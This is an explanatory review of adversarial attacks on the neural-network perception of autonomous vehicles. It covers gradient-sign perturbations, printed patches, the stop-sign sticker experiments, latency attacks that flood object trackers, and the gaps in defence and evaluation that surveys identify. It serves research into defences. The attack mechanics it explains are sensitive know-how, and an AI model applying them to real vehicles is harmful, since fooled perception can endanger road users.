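# Security of deep neural networks in smart vehicles: open gaps in real-time defence and scalable evaluation

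## What do neural networks do in a car, and how can they be fooled?

A smart vehicle is a car that measures its surroundings with sensors and uses software to do some or all of the driving. The engineering body SAE International sorts such cars into six levels, which are described in *Securing DNN for smart vehicles* (Almutairi and Barnawi, 2023), a survey of attacks and defences. At level 0 a human drives, and the car at most warns or brakes in an emergency. At level 5 the car drives itself everywhere and in all conditions. Level 4 cars, which drive themselves under limited conditions, are already on public roads. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, announced in February that its sixth-generation system would begin driving with nobody at the wheel.

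These cars interpret their surroundings mostly with deep neural networks. These are programs with many layers of simple arithmetic, whose numerical weights come from training on large numbers of labelled examples. They are very good at finding pedestrians, cars and signs in sensor data. But a person who changes the input in the right way can make the network give a wrong answer, sometimes with a change too small for a human to notice. Security researchers have studied this weakness for more than a decade.

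### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

The new Waymo vehicle carries 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, according to Electrek. A camera records a flat colour image. A LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and turns the reflections into a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, reports that cameras do poorly in low light, while radar keeps working in fog and rain. The ratings below come from *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of detection methods for autonomous vehicles.

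| Sensor | Angular resolution | Accuracy of distance | Measurement of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | High | Moderate | None |
| LiDAR | Very high | Very high | Limited |
| Radar | Low | High | Very high |

Many vehicles combine the three streams (sensor fusion). But the camera matters most for recognising a stop sign, because the sign differs from other metal plates on poles mainly in its paint.

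Suppose the car is approaching one. The camera delivers a frame, a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The frame goes to the detector, the network that finds and labels objects in one frame of sensor data. According to *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), industry systems such as Baidu's Apollo typically use one-stage detectors because they are fast. These detectors locate and classify objects in a single pass, and the best-known family is YOLO, short for "you only look once".

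A detector of this kind outputs candidates for many positions in the image, far more than there are objects. Each candidate has a rectangular box, a class label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One sign may have a dozen overlapping candidates. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the YOLOv5 version can pass on up to 25,000 candidates per frame, and YOLOv8 up to 8,000.

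Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is the clean-up step that follows. It is ordinary code, with no learning in it, and it works like this:

1. Drop every candidate whose score lies below a confidence threshold. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, use 0.3, a common setting.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by score.
3. Keep the best box and compare every other box with it. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Delete each box whose IoU with the best one exceeds a second threshold, 0.4 in the same work.
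4. Go to the best box still undecided and repeat.

If two candidate boxes for the sign are each 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. Their IoU is therefore 0.67, and the detector discards the one with the lower score. Boxes around two signs on opposite sides of the road share no pixels, so the detector keeps both.

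With a confidence threshold of 0.3, a candidate that scores 0.31 goes on to the next stage and one that scores 0.29 is discarded. An attacker can therefore hide the sign by pushing the scores of all its candidates just below the threshold.

NMS is also unusual for a component in a real-time system because its workload depends on the picture. With N boxes left after the first step, it may have to compare every pair, which takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or 1,225 for 50 boxes and about 12.5 million for 5,000. Run time does not rise in exact proportion to the number of comparisons. *Overload* (2023), a study of attacks on detector speed, found that run time stays flat at first, because fixed overheads dominate when there are few boxes, and climbs later. Software limits can also reduce the work. The NMS function from Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO versions, accepts at most 30,000 boxes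 and by default returns at most 300. The output limit applies after the comparisons, so it only shortens the list for the next stage.

The neural network itself usually performs the same multiplications for an empty road as for a crowded crossing, provided the image size is the same. Some newer detectors do without NMS by learning to produce a single box per object. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present one such family in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, but write that most detectors built on convolutional networks (the usual type for images) still depend on NMS.

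After NMS, the stop sign is one box in one frame. The tracker links detections across frames so that each object keeps its identity. In the common design, tracking-by-detection, it maintains a pool of tracks, one for each object it is following, and processes every new frame in three steps. First, it predicts where each track should now be, typically with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements. Second, it matches these predictions to the new detections. For M tracks and N detections, it computes an M × N table of matching costs, and a procedure such as the Hungarian algorithm picks the pairing with the lowest total. Third, it updates the pool. Under the usual rules, as Ma and colleagues describe them, a detection without a matching track stays unconfirmed until it has appeared in H consecutive frames, and a track without a matching detection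 stays in the pool as "lost" for R frames.

These two waiting periods filter out flicker. If the detector misses the sign in a single frame, the track survives, and a reflection that looks like a sign for one frame never becomes an object. But the waiting periods also let false detections accumulate in the tracker. Suppose the detector can output up to 300 boxes per frame and R is 30. If false boxes keep appearing in new places for long enough to become tracks, the pool can in principle grow toward 9,000 entries, because each track remains after its box disappears. The cost table grows with the pool, and the time needed for matching can grow as fast as the cube of the larger of M and N. Gu and colleagues point out that a limit on detections therefore bounds only one side of the table.

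Detection and tracking are part of the perception pipeline, which turns raw sensor data into a list of objects. The planner uses this list to predict how other road users will move and to choose a path and a speed. For a stop sign at a known distance, it plans a deceleration, and the controller turns the plan into brake pressure. Khan and colleagues stress that each module treats the previous module's output as correct. An error in perception can therefore pass through planning and control without any component failing.

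The stages do not wait politely for one another, either. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, give the example of a drone whose detector runs about 30 times a second, its path planner about 10 times and its flight controller about 200 times. Each part works from the newest data it has. When a detection arrives late, the planner goes on using an older picture of the road. (Some recent vehicles replace much of this chain with a single large network, which changes the architecture but still leaves a network reading sensor data.)

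### How a small change becomes a wrong answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and, with it, a one-step recipe that has been the textbook case ever since, the fast gradient sign method:

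x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x_adv is the altered one. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is for the true label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce L, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase L. The gradient ∇L contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label instead and subtracts the step.

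Such a tiny step can have a large effect because the changes add up across many inputs. A single unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input with a positive weight is raised by ε and every input with a negative weight is lowered by ε, the sum rises by ε · m · n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, the sum can move by roughly 1,050 times the average weight, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear sums, not because they are so complicated, as others had supposed.

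They also stressed that the same altered image often fools networks with a different design and different training data. This property, called transferability, gives attackers a chance of fooling a network they cannot inspect.

### From pixels to printed patterns

An attacker at the roadside cannot change every pixel in the frame, as the one-step formula does, but can put an object into the scene. The adversarial patch is based on this idea. It is a printed or projected pattern, confined to one region of the scene, that makes a network err. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Adversarial Patch*, using a sticker on a table. A standard classifier labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before they placed the sticker next to the banana, and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. They did not try to hide the change, which let them make a pattern that worked in scenes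 they had never photographed.

In the notation that Wu and colleagues use for road scenes, a patch turns an image x into

x_adv = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

P is the patch as printed. A is a transformation that scales, rotates and moves the patch to where it would appear in the camera's view. M is a mask with the value 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term pastes in the patch, and the second keeps the rest of the scene unchanged. The formula has no ε because the attacker can change the pixels inside the mask by any amount.

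A is the difficult part, because a moving car's camera never records the patch the same way twice. At a steady 20 miles an hour, a car covers the last 250 feet to a sign in about 8.5 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 255 views. Over that time the sign grows from a few pixels to a few hundred, the viewing angle widens, shadows cross the sign, and the camera adds noise. A pattern computed for one exact view depends on fine differences between neighbouring pixels, which distance and blur erase first. In early experiments, adversarial images made for a single view often stopped working after a slight change of angle.

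Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found the way round it, which they called expectation over transformation. Instead of maximising the probability of the wrong label y* for one image, they maximised its average over a whole distribution T of possible views:

maximise E[ log Pr(y* | t(x_adv)) ], with t drawn at random from T

Each t is one combination of distance, rotation, lighting, camera noise and printing error. At every step of the optimisation, the computer samples a few new combinations and improves the pattern's average performance across them. The team 3D-printed a turtle with a texture made this way and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle, the target they had picked at random, in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. The attack worked less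 well on a baseball, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso", 31 given another wrong label and 10 labelled correctly. A wider range of views requires a stronger alteration, so a pattern that works from every viewpoint is usually visible to people.

### Who attacks, and what for

A threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker that security researchers state in advance. Results under different threat models are hard to compare.

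A digital attack changes the image data after the camera has recorded it, which in a real car would require access to the car's electronics. A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera. Wu and colleagues, for example, allow patterns on, near or projected onto an object but rule out tampering with the image stream. Related attacks target the sensor hardware. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe blinding a camera with strong light and sending false reflections to a LiDAR. These attacks require knowledge of the sensor but not of the network that processes its data.

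The second assumption is how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute ∇L directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to the network's outputs at most. One option is then to estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing the scores, which takes many queries. The other is to build the attack on different networks and rely on it transferring to the target. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and applying it to a fifth. The patch worked, but it had to cover more of the image. Grey-box attacks assume partial knowledge. Ma and colleagues, for example, assume full knowledge of the detector and none of the tracker, arguing that trackers in different driving systems are similar.

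The attacker's goal can be any of four:

- Hiding an object. The stop sign's candidates fall below the threshold and the planner never hears of a sign.
- Creating one. A pattern or a false signal yields a phantom car or pedestrian, and the vehicle may brake hard for nothing.
- Mislabelling one. The box stays where it is and the label changes, say from "stop" to a speed limit.
- Slowing the system. In a latency attack, a flood of phantom candidates makes NMS or the tracker late, even if the real objects are all still on the list.

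### What the scores measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of frames or trials in which the attack achieves its stated goal, and that goal differs between studies. Wu and colleagues count a frame as a success for the attacker if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or draws the box in the wrong place. Other researchers count only frames in which the detector gives the exact wrong label they were aiming for, which is a much stricter test. The denominator also varies, because careful researchers exclude images that the network got wrong before the attack. A rate per frame also differs from a rate per drive. An ASR of 80% of frames could mean that the detector fails for most of every approach to the sign, or that it fails completely on four approaches in five.

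Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's overall performance on a scale from 0 to 1. For each class of object, it combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real objects that get a box) across all confidence thresholds, then averages over the classes. The YOLO26 models of Jocher and colleagues score between 0.409 and 0.575 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Many papers would write these scores as 40.9 and 57.5. Researchers on defences mostly report mAP on clean images, to show how much a defence worsens detection in ordinary driving. mAP is a weak measure of danger because a patch that hides one stop sign hardly changes an average over thousands of photographs.

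An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. A low ASR against attacks designed without that knowledge is weak evidence that a defence will stop adaptive ones. For example, a filter that finds and erases patches by their busy, high-contrast texture may work very well against existing patches, but Wu and colleagues got past one such filter simply by making the texture smooth. Their own defence draws random numbers for every frame, and their strong attacker knows everything about the defence except those numbers.

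### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017, usually cited by its 2018 conference version) made the subject famous. Its method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), applies the averaging idea to road signs. It uses real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles as well as computer-made variations, keeps the alteration within the sign's surface, and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The best-known variant adds a few black and white stickers that could be mistaken for graffiti.

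The team trained two classifiers. The first, LISA-CNN, distinguished 17 American signs with 91% accuracy. The second, GTSRB-CNN, used a German collection with American stop signs swapped in and reached 95.7%. The attacks assumed white-box knowledge of the classifiers. In the stationary test, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off to the side. In the drive-by test, a phone camera in a car recorded the approach from about 250 feet, on a straight track at up to 20 miles an hour, and the team ran the classifier on every tenth frame. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the exact label the team had chosen, a speed limit. The team counted only images whose unaltered counterpart the classifier had read correctly.

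| Alteration of the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary ASR | Drive-by ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti text | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These success rates are high and were startling for a physical attack in 2017, but they come from small samples. With 15 photographs per condition, each photograph changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. Some of the successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with abstract stickers a score of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". The team did not control the lighting, as Almutairi and Barnawi also point out.

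A larger reservation is that both networks were classifiers, which assign one label to one picture, and a person had cropped every picture to the sign beforehand. A car's detector must find the sign in the full frame, where an attacker has to defeat every overlapping candidate, and its tracker then smooths over the frames in which the attack fails. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced the careful crop with a partly random one, the rate at which the attack produced the chosen label fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although the networks still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases respectively. Lu and colleagues tested altered road signs on the detectors of the time and reported that the attack failed. Eykholt's group responded with a version of RP2 that worked against YOLO. Later sections cover how such attacks have since performed against newer detectors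 and whole vehicles.

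## Which gaps have surveys of the field identified?

The stop-sign experiments tested one kind of attack on two networks, whereas surveys compare many such papers and usually end by listing what is still missing. The early surveys were broad. Khan and colleagues class a 2019 overview by Ren and colleagues among works on the security of robotic platforms in general, and the 2021 survey by Deng and colleagues covered attacks on every stage of a deep-learning driving system. In 2023 Almutairi and Barnawi reviewed attacks, defences and test methods together, because they found that earlier surveys covered either digital attacks or physical ones. Two surveys from 2026 are more specialised. Khan and colleagues classify attacks on perception, and Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, map every point at which someone could attack a car's vision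 system.

### The list from 2023

Almutairi and Barnawi mainly criticise defences for each working against only one kind of attack. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, helps against the attacks used to create those inputs but not against new ones. One denoiser in their survey stopped the fast gradient sign method but failed against projected gradient descent, which repeats the same kind of step many times. When its designers combined it with image encryption, it withstood projected gradient descent but became less accurate on clean images.

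That loss of accuracy is itself a gap. A different denoiser reduced a network's accuracy on clean images from 95% to 90%, so the network makes twice as many mistakes on ordinary images, whether or not it is ever attacked. Gupta and Passerone add that networks hardened by adversarial training reveal more about their training data, so an outsider can more easily work out whether a particular image was in it.

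Almutairi and Barnawi also list certified defences as a research goal, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. They report an attack that produced altered images with false certificates.

They also criticise testing for its lack of scale and variety. One of the three test tools they compare cannot handle large datasets, and another checks only steering angles. Adversarial examples do not solve this, because they test only a small part of what a network has learned. New test images also need labels, which take a lot of manual work. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) had described much the same problem in *Testing machine learning based systems*, after classifying 70 papers on the subject. The space of possible inputs is too large to cover, and in a complex setting such as traffic even people may struggle to define the correct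 behaviour. The survey lists realistic test inputs and reliable metrics and benchmarks among the open challenges.

The rest of the 2023 list concerns sensors and data. Almutairi and Barnawi found little research on networks that process 3D point clouds, and its results had changed quickly. Early attacks did not transfer to unseen networks, but newer ones did, with a success rate of 40%. They ask for new datasets because the existing ones contain few classes and scenes. They also recommend more cameras, each feeding its own network, with a majority vote to combine the outputs. A vote helps only if the networks fail independently, which is doubtful because attacks can transfer between networks.

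### Speed without numbers

The real-time problem hardly appears on this list. Almutairi and Barnawi write that a network must detect objects accurately in real time, but they set no deadline. They comment on the speed of three of the seven defences in their comparison table, but give no running times. They call one slow and resource-hungry, and another not time-consuming.

The remaining one is the denoiser that lowered accuracy by five points, published by Sutanto and Lee in 2020. It reconstructs each image over many rounds of optimisation. Sutanto and Lee did not report how many rounds it needs or how long they take, so Almutairi and Barnawi conclude that nobody can judge from the study whether it would work in a safety-critical system. Almutairi and Barnawi suggest that a car under attack could wait for instructions from a central authority, double-check its decisions over a 5G connection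 or hand control to a remote operator, but they also do not estimate how long any of these would take.

Gupta and Passerone come closer to naming the problem. Citing the 2021 survey by Deng and colleagues, they write that adversarial training and input cleaning both tend to lower accuracy on clean data and add delay. Input cleaning clearly adds delay because it is extra work on every frame. Adversarial training changes a network's weights, so it adds delay on the road only if the hardened network also has to be larger. Gupta and Passerone conclude that engineers must consider the system's latency and accuracy budgets when choosing a defence. They refer the reader to their chapter on system architecture for those budgets, but that chapter contains no figure in milliseconds.

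Attack studies also rarely deal with processing time. Khan and colleagues list only two of the 48 studies they reviewed under processing time, one aimed at camera-based tracking and one at LiDAR detection. The surveys do not establish that defences are too slow, because for most defences they do not give the numbers needed to judge.

### What 48 attack studies cover

Khan and colleagues started with 124 candidate papers and kept 48, all peer-reviewed and published between 2019 and 2025. By their classification, 17 of these attack camera perception, 17 LiDAR and seven radar, while the other seven address systems that combine sensors. They also sorted the studies by the point at which the attack interferes. It acts on the raw input in 41 studies, on the processing in seven and on the fusion step in six. (The total exceeds 48 because some attacks act at more than one point.)

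They draw three gaps from these counts:

1. Few researchers attack several sensors at once. Even among the seven studies of fusion systems, some manipulate a single sensor and observe whether the combined result fails.
2. Researchers look for immediate effects, such as a misread sign or a phantom car. Khan and colleagues found no study of attacks that degrade perception gradually. They propose research on malicious software that slowly shifts a LiDAR's calibration, which would require access to the car's electronics.
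3. Most evidence comes from recorded datasets and simulators. Only 15 papers include real-world tests, and even fewer cover varied weather and light.

Khan and colleagues also give four root causes for these gaps. First, coordinated attacks are hard to stage because they need expensive hardware and precise timing, and manufacturers rarely let academics see their fusion software. Second, many researchers assume that fusion is secure because it is redundant. Third, the common simulators were built for developing cars and have no native support for physical attacks such as a laser aimed at a sensor, while outdoor tests require a closed track, a safety driver and an instrumented car. Fourth, expertise is scattered, so someone who can spoof a LiDAR may know little about adversarial patches, and vice versa. These causes explain the first and third gaps reasonably well, but Khan and colleagues give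 no specific cause for the shortage of work on gradual attacks.

In 2023, Almutairi and Barnawi recommended more sensors as a remedy, as do many papers on attacks. Khan and colleagues' criticism of fusion applies directly to this advice. They count 16 papers that offer fusion as a defence and object that none contains evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. They support the objection with a simulated attack on a camera and a LiDAR together.

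Gupta and Passerone distinguish eight types of attack on a system's training data, models and inputs. Only one, which they call evasion, covers adversarial examples. The others include poisoning the training data, stealing the model and intercepting messages between components. But evasion is among the easiest to carry out. A printed patch and a line of sight can be enough, and an attacker can put copies of the patch in many places, whereas poisoning generally requires privileged access to the manufacturer's data.

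The gap Gupta and Passerone stress is that results are hard to compare across vehicles. According to their overview of commercial systems, Tesla uses eight to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR, while Baidu's Apollo RT6 robotaxi has 12 cameras, eight LiDARs and six radars. An attack that blinds one of these cars may leave the other with several working sensors. Gupta and Passerone therefore call for common datasets, metrics and test protocols.

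| Gap | Surveys that name it | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow defences | Almutairi and Barnawi; Khan and colleagues | Each defence fits one kind of attack |
| Running time | Almutairi and Barnawi; Gupta and Passerone | Missing measurements; a trade-off without figures |
| Lost accuracy | Almutairi and Barnawi; Gupta and Passerone | Hardened networks make more errors on clean data |
| Proofs | Almutairi and Barnawi | Certified defence as a research goal |
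| Testing | All three | Poor scaling; unsuitable simulators; no common benchmark |
| Real-world evidence | Khan and colleagues | 15 of 48 studies |
| 3D perception | Almutairi and Barnawi | Little research on attacks or defences |
| Several sensors | Almutairi and Barnawi; Khan and colleagues | A call for more sensors; a warning that fusion is untested |
| Gradual attacks | Khan and colleagues | No studies found |

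### Have attacks caused crashes?

The sources do not support a claim that Almutairi and Barnawi use to motivate their survey. They write that autonomous vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles, a higher rate than human drivers, and that the main reason is the frequency of attacks on the vehicles' neural networks. If that were true, the attacks in this literature would regularly be causing crashes.

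For the accident rate, they cite a National Law Review article. Clifford Law Offices, a Chicago law firm, probably wrote it, since the firm's *The Potential Dangers of Driverless Cars* (2022) refers to an article the firm wrote for that publication. On another page, the firm gives the figure of 9.1, compared with 4.1 for regular vehicles, and blames the vast majority of the accidents on distracted human drivers. The page mentions hackers, but its example is a 2015 exercise in which they took over a Jeep through its entertainment system.

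Both figures match those of Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*. Test cars from Google, Delphi and Audi drove about 1.2 million miles in autonomous mode between 2012 and September 2015 and had 11 crashes, or 9.1 per million miles. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 16.3. The interval for conventional vehicles, corrected for unreported crashes, is 3.5 to 4.7. Because the intervals overlap, Schoettle and Sivak could not rule out that the self-driving cars were safer. A few months later, a Virginia Tech study commissioned by Google found a lower crash rate for self-driving cars than for conventional ones, 3.2 per million miles against 4.2, according to Insurance Journal's *Crash Rates Lower for Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

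Drivers of conventional vehicles were at fault in all 11 crashes. Eight were rear-end collisions, and in eight the self-driving car was stationary or moving at no more than 5 miles an hour. A sticker that misleads a car's image recognition does not explain why another driver hit the car from behind in slow traffic. All 11 crashes also happened well before Eykholt and colleagues published their stop-sign attack in 2017.

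For the alleged cause, Almutairi and Barnawi cite the review of testing methods by Riccio and colleagues described above. That review studies testing research, not road accidents, and its 33 research questions concern the problems that testing papers address, the methods they propose, how researchers evaluate those methods, and who publishes where.

Neither Almutairi and Barnawi nor Khan and colleagues name a crash on a public road that anyone has traced to an adversarial example. Almutairi and Barnawi describe the collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in Arizona, but they attribute it to an ordinary misclassification, with no attacker involved. Khan and colleagues mention 617 crashes of autonomous vehicles reported to the American road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but do not attribute any of them to an attack. Crashes caused by attacks may still have happened,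 since an investigator would have to think of looking for a manipulated sign or a projected pattern. The case for taking these attacks seriously is therefore based on experiments rather than accident statistics.

### The limits of counting papers

The number of papers on an attack reflects what researchers have worked on, which depends partly on convenience. There are many papers on camera attacks because these need little more than a printer and a public dataset. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a thinly studied route of attack is not necessarily impossible. Similarly, eight papers on laser-based LiDAR spoofing show that several groups have the equipment, but not that drivers are likely to encounter the attack.

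The categories can be loose, too. Khan and colleagues write that about 75% of the papers propose no defence or only a narrow one, and that 16 of the 48, or 33%, introduce defences designed for threats to several sensors. Those shares total more than 100%, so some papers must be counted in both groups. The numbers are good enough to show that work on fusion is scarce, but not to measure small differences.

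The more serious limit is the choice of data and systems in the underlying studies. About half of the 48 papers use KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, or a dataset derived from it. Most test networks that academics can download, such as YOLOv3, or open driving software such as Baidu's Apollo. A production car runs networks, filters and fusion rules that its manufacturer keeps private and changes through software updates. An attack that works on a public detector may or may not work against those additional layers. Surveys of academic papers usually lack the evidence to settle this, and a manufacturer that has tested its own cars has little reason to publish the failures.

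## How much time does perception have, and can an attacker use it up?

A defence that adds 20 ms to every frame may be harmless in one car but too slow for another. To tell which, engineers need a deadline, the latest time at which a perception result is still useful to the vehicle's controller, but the surveys do not set one. Attackers can also try to make perception miss this deadline, since even a correct object list is no use if it arrives after the car should have braked.

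### Latency, throughput and the worst case

Latency is the time from when the camera records a frame until its object list is ready. Throughput is the number of frames that perception finishes per second. Suppose perception has three stages of 30 ms each, and each stage starts on a new frame as soon as it has passed on the previous one. The pipeline then delivers a result every 30 ms, or about 33 per second. Each result describes the road as it was 90 ms earlier, a delay that can't be calculated from the frame rate alone.

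Latency and throughput become linked once a stage falls behind. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a frame every 33.3 ms. If processing takes 40 ms per frame and the software queues the waiting frames, each frame waits 6.7 ms longer than the one before, and after 100 frames perception is two-thirds of a second behind. The software can drop frames instead, which keeps the data fresh but leaves gaps.

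Average processing time is also a poor guide, because it may hardly change when a few frames are late. If 1% of frames are late at 30 frames a second, the car gets a late result about every three seconds. Engineers therefore often report the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of frames finish. For safety, they would like the worst-case execution time, an upper bound that holds for every possible input. In their September 2026 survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues note that the slowest run an attacker has found does not establish this bound, because a slower one may exist. Proving a bound is especially hard on graphics processors (GPUs), where caches, competing programs and changing clock speeds affect the timing. Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how late the late frames are and how many occur in a row.

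### Where the 33 ms and 100 ms figures come from

*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 33 ms, the time between frames at a standard 30 frames a second, as the response time, and 16.6 ms for demanding tasks at 60. A detector that meets this limit keeps up with its camera. But the limit depends only on the frame rate, so it doesn't account for how quickly the car must brake for a pedestrian. A camera running at 10 frames a second would raise the limit to 100 ms without making the road any safer.

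Researchers usually trace the more common 100 ms figure to a different source, a 2018 paper on computer hardware for self-driving cars. In it, Lin and colleagues argued that such a car should react faster than the fastest human drivers, who need 100 to 150 ms. That is a sensible design goal, but it is based on human reaction times, so a car that takes slightly longer than 100 ms will not necessarily crash.

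To see what a delay costs, multiply it by the speed. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 m every second.

| Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | 0.5 m | 1.1 m |
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 17 m |
| 1.5 s | 21 m | 50 m |
| 2.5 s | 35 m | 83 m |

Whether the car can spare that distance depends on the situation. A car braking at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, needs 13.8 m to stop from 50 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead, the remaining 26 m give perception, planning and the brakes a combined 1.9 s to respond. If the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, they have 0.09 s. At 30 km/h, the same 15 m allow 1.2 s. The deadline can change by a factor of 20 within one drive.

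Gu and colleagues object to the 30 ms time limit that one attack study adopted for cars at SAE levels 4 and 5. The levels define no such limit, and the acceptable delay depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance, system design and control policy.

When perception is late, the planner still has the predicted positions of objects that the tracker was already following. The delay matters most for recent changes, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a car ahead starting to brake.

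### Could another computer do the checking?

Some defences need more computing power than a car has to spare, so researchers have proposed running them elsewhere. Wu and co-authors' 2020 defence relies on 5G and a computer at the edge of the mobile network. Almutairi and Barnawi suggest that a central authority instruct a car under attack, which would put the decision even further from the car.

The time for a remote check includes sending the data, waiting in a queue, running the check and returning an answer. Chen and colleagues warned in *Overload* that communication with a data centre may take too long for many real-time applications. The sending time depends heavily on how much data the car sends. Wang, Song and colleagues put one LiDAR frame at 4 MB in *CP-FREEZER*, a study of cars that share sensor data by radio. At 100 megabits a second, that frame takes 0.32 s to send, during which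 a car at 50 km/h travels 4.4 m. A compressed 20 kB picture of a single sign takes less than 2 ms to send.

So the sending time does not rule out small checks. The worst case is more of a problem, because a car may be in a tunnel or share a crowded network cell with hundreds of others when it needs the answer, and it cannot postpone braking until the connection returns. A human operator or central authority would probably need seconds to respond, and the car would travel another 14 m each second.

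An attacker can also overload the remote computer. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on systems in which a small network on the device forwards only uncertain images to the cloud. The attacker alters images to make the small network uncertain more often. This raised demand on the cloud by a factor of only 2.16, but near full capacity the 99th-percentile waiting time of honest users rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8. In a related test with a flood of fake users, a limit on total admissions cut that time from about 1.7 s to 85 ms, but the system then refused 52% of legitimate requests from unauthenticated users, up from 3%.

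Remote help makes more sense for objects that don't move. One defence in the survey compares a traffic sign with older Street View pictures of the same place and takes a majority vote. Its developers report that it stopped every altered sign in their tests. A car could download such pictures before the trip, so the connection's delay would hardly matter. Older pictures can't show where a pedestrian is now, so the car has to be able to make decisions about moving objects without outside help.

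### How phantom boxes become delay

A latency attack uses an input that is normal in size, and may look normal, but makes the system do far more internal work than usual. Gu and colleagues call this "intermediate-work amplification". In camera perception, the extra work usually comes from phantom boxes that flood NMS (the clean-up step after detection) and then the tracker.

For NMS, Wang and colleagues give a running time that depends on the hardware:

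T_NMS = α · C² / S + β · C / B

C is the number of candidate boxes entering NMS, S is the speed at which the processor compares boxes, B is the rate at which data moves between the GPU and the main processor, and α and β are measured constants. The first term covers the comparisons and dominates on small embedded computers. On desktop GPUs, data transfer takes most of the time, so a faster GPU alone does not remove the bottleneck. The tracker's matching adds more time, which can grow as fast as the cube of the number of tracks.

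A large slowdown of one stage may still be a small slowdown of the whole pipeline. If a stage normally takes up a share f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the pipeline as a whole becomes

A_total = 1 + f · (A − 1)

times slower, provided that the stages run one after another. With a normal total time T and a deadline D, the pipeline is late only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

If a pipeline takes 20 ms, including 1 ms for tracking, an attacker must make tracking more than 14 times slower to break a 33 ms deadline and more than 81 times slower to break a 100 ms deadline. Because tracking is a small part of the total, an attack on it slows the whole pipeline by a much smaller factor. According to the survey, the SlowTrack attack slowed tracking by a factor of 454 on average but the whole pipeline by a factor of 28, which is consistent with tracking normally taking about 6%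 of the pipeline's time.

### Filling the tracker

*SlowTrack* (2023) comes from four of the five researchers who later built SlowPerception. It describes an attack that alters the digital camera image so that phantom objects keep appearing and disappearing in different regions, and the tracker accumulates tracks for all of them. In a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software, about 95% of attacked drives ended in a crash, compared with about 30% under earlier latency attacks. The team said it was unclear whether the attack would work in the physical world.

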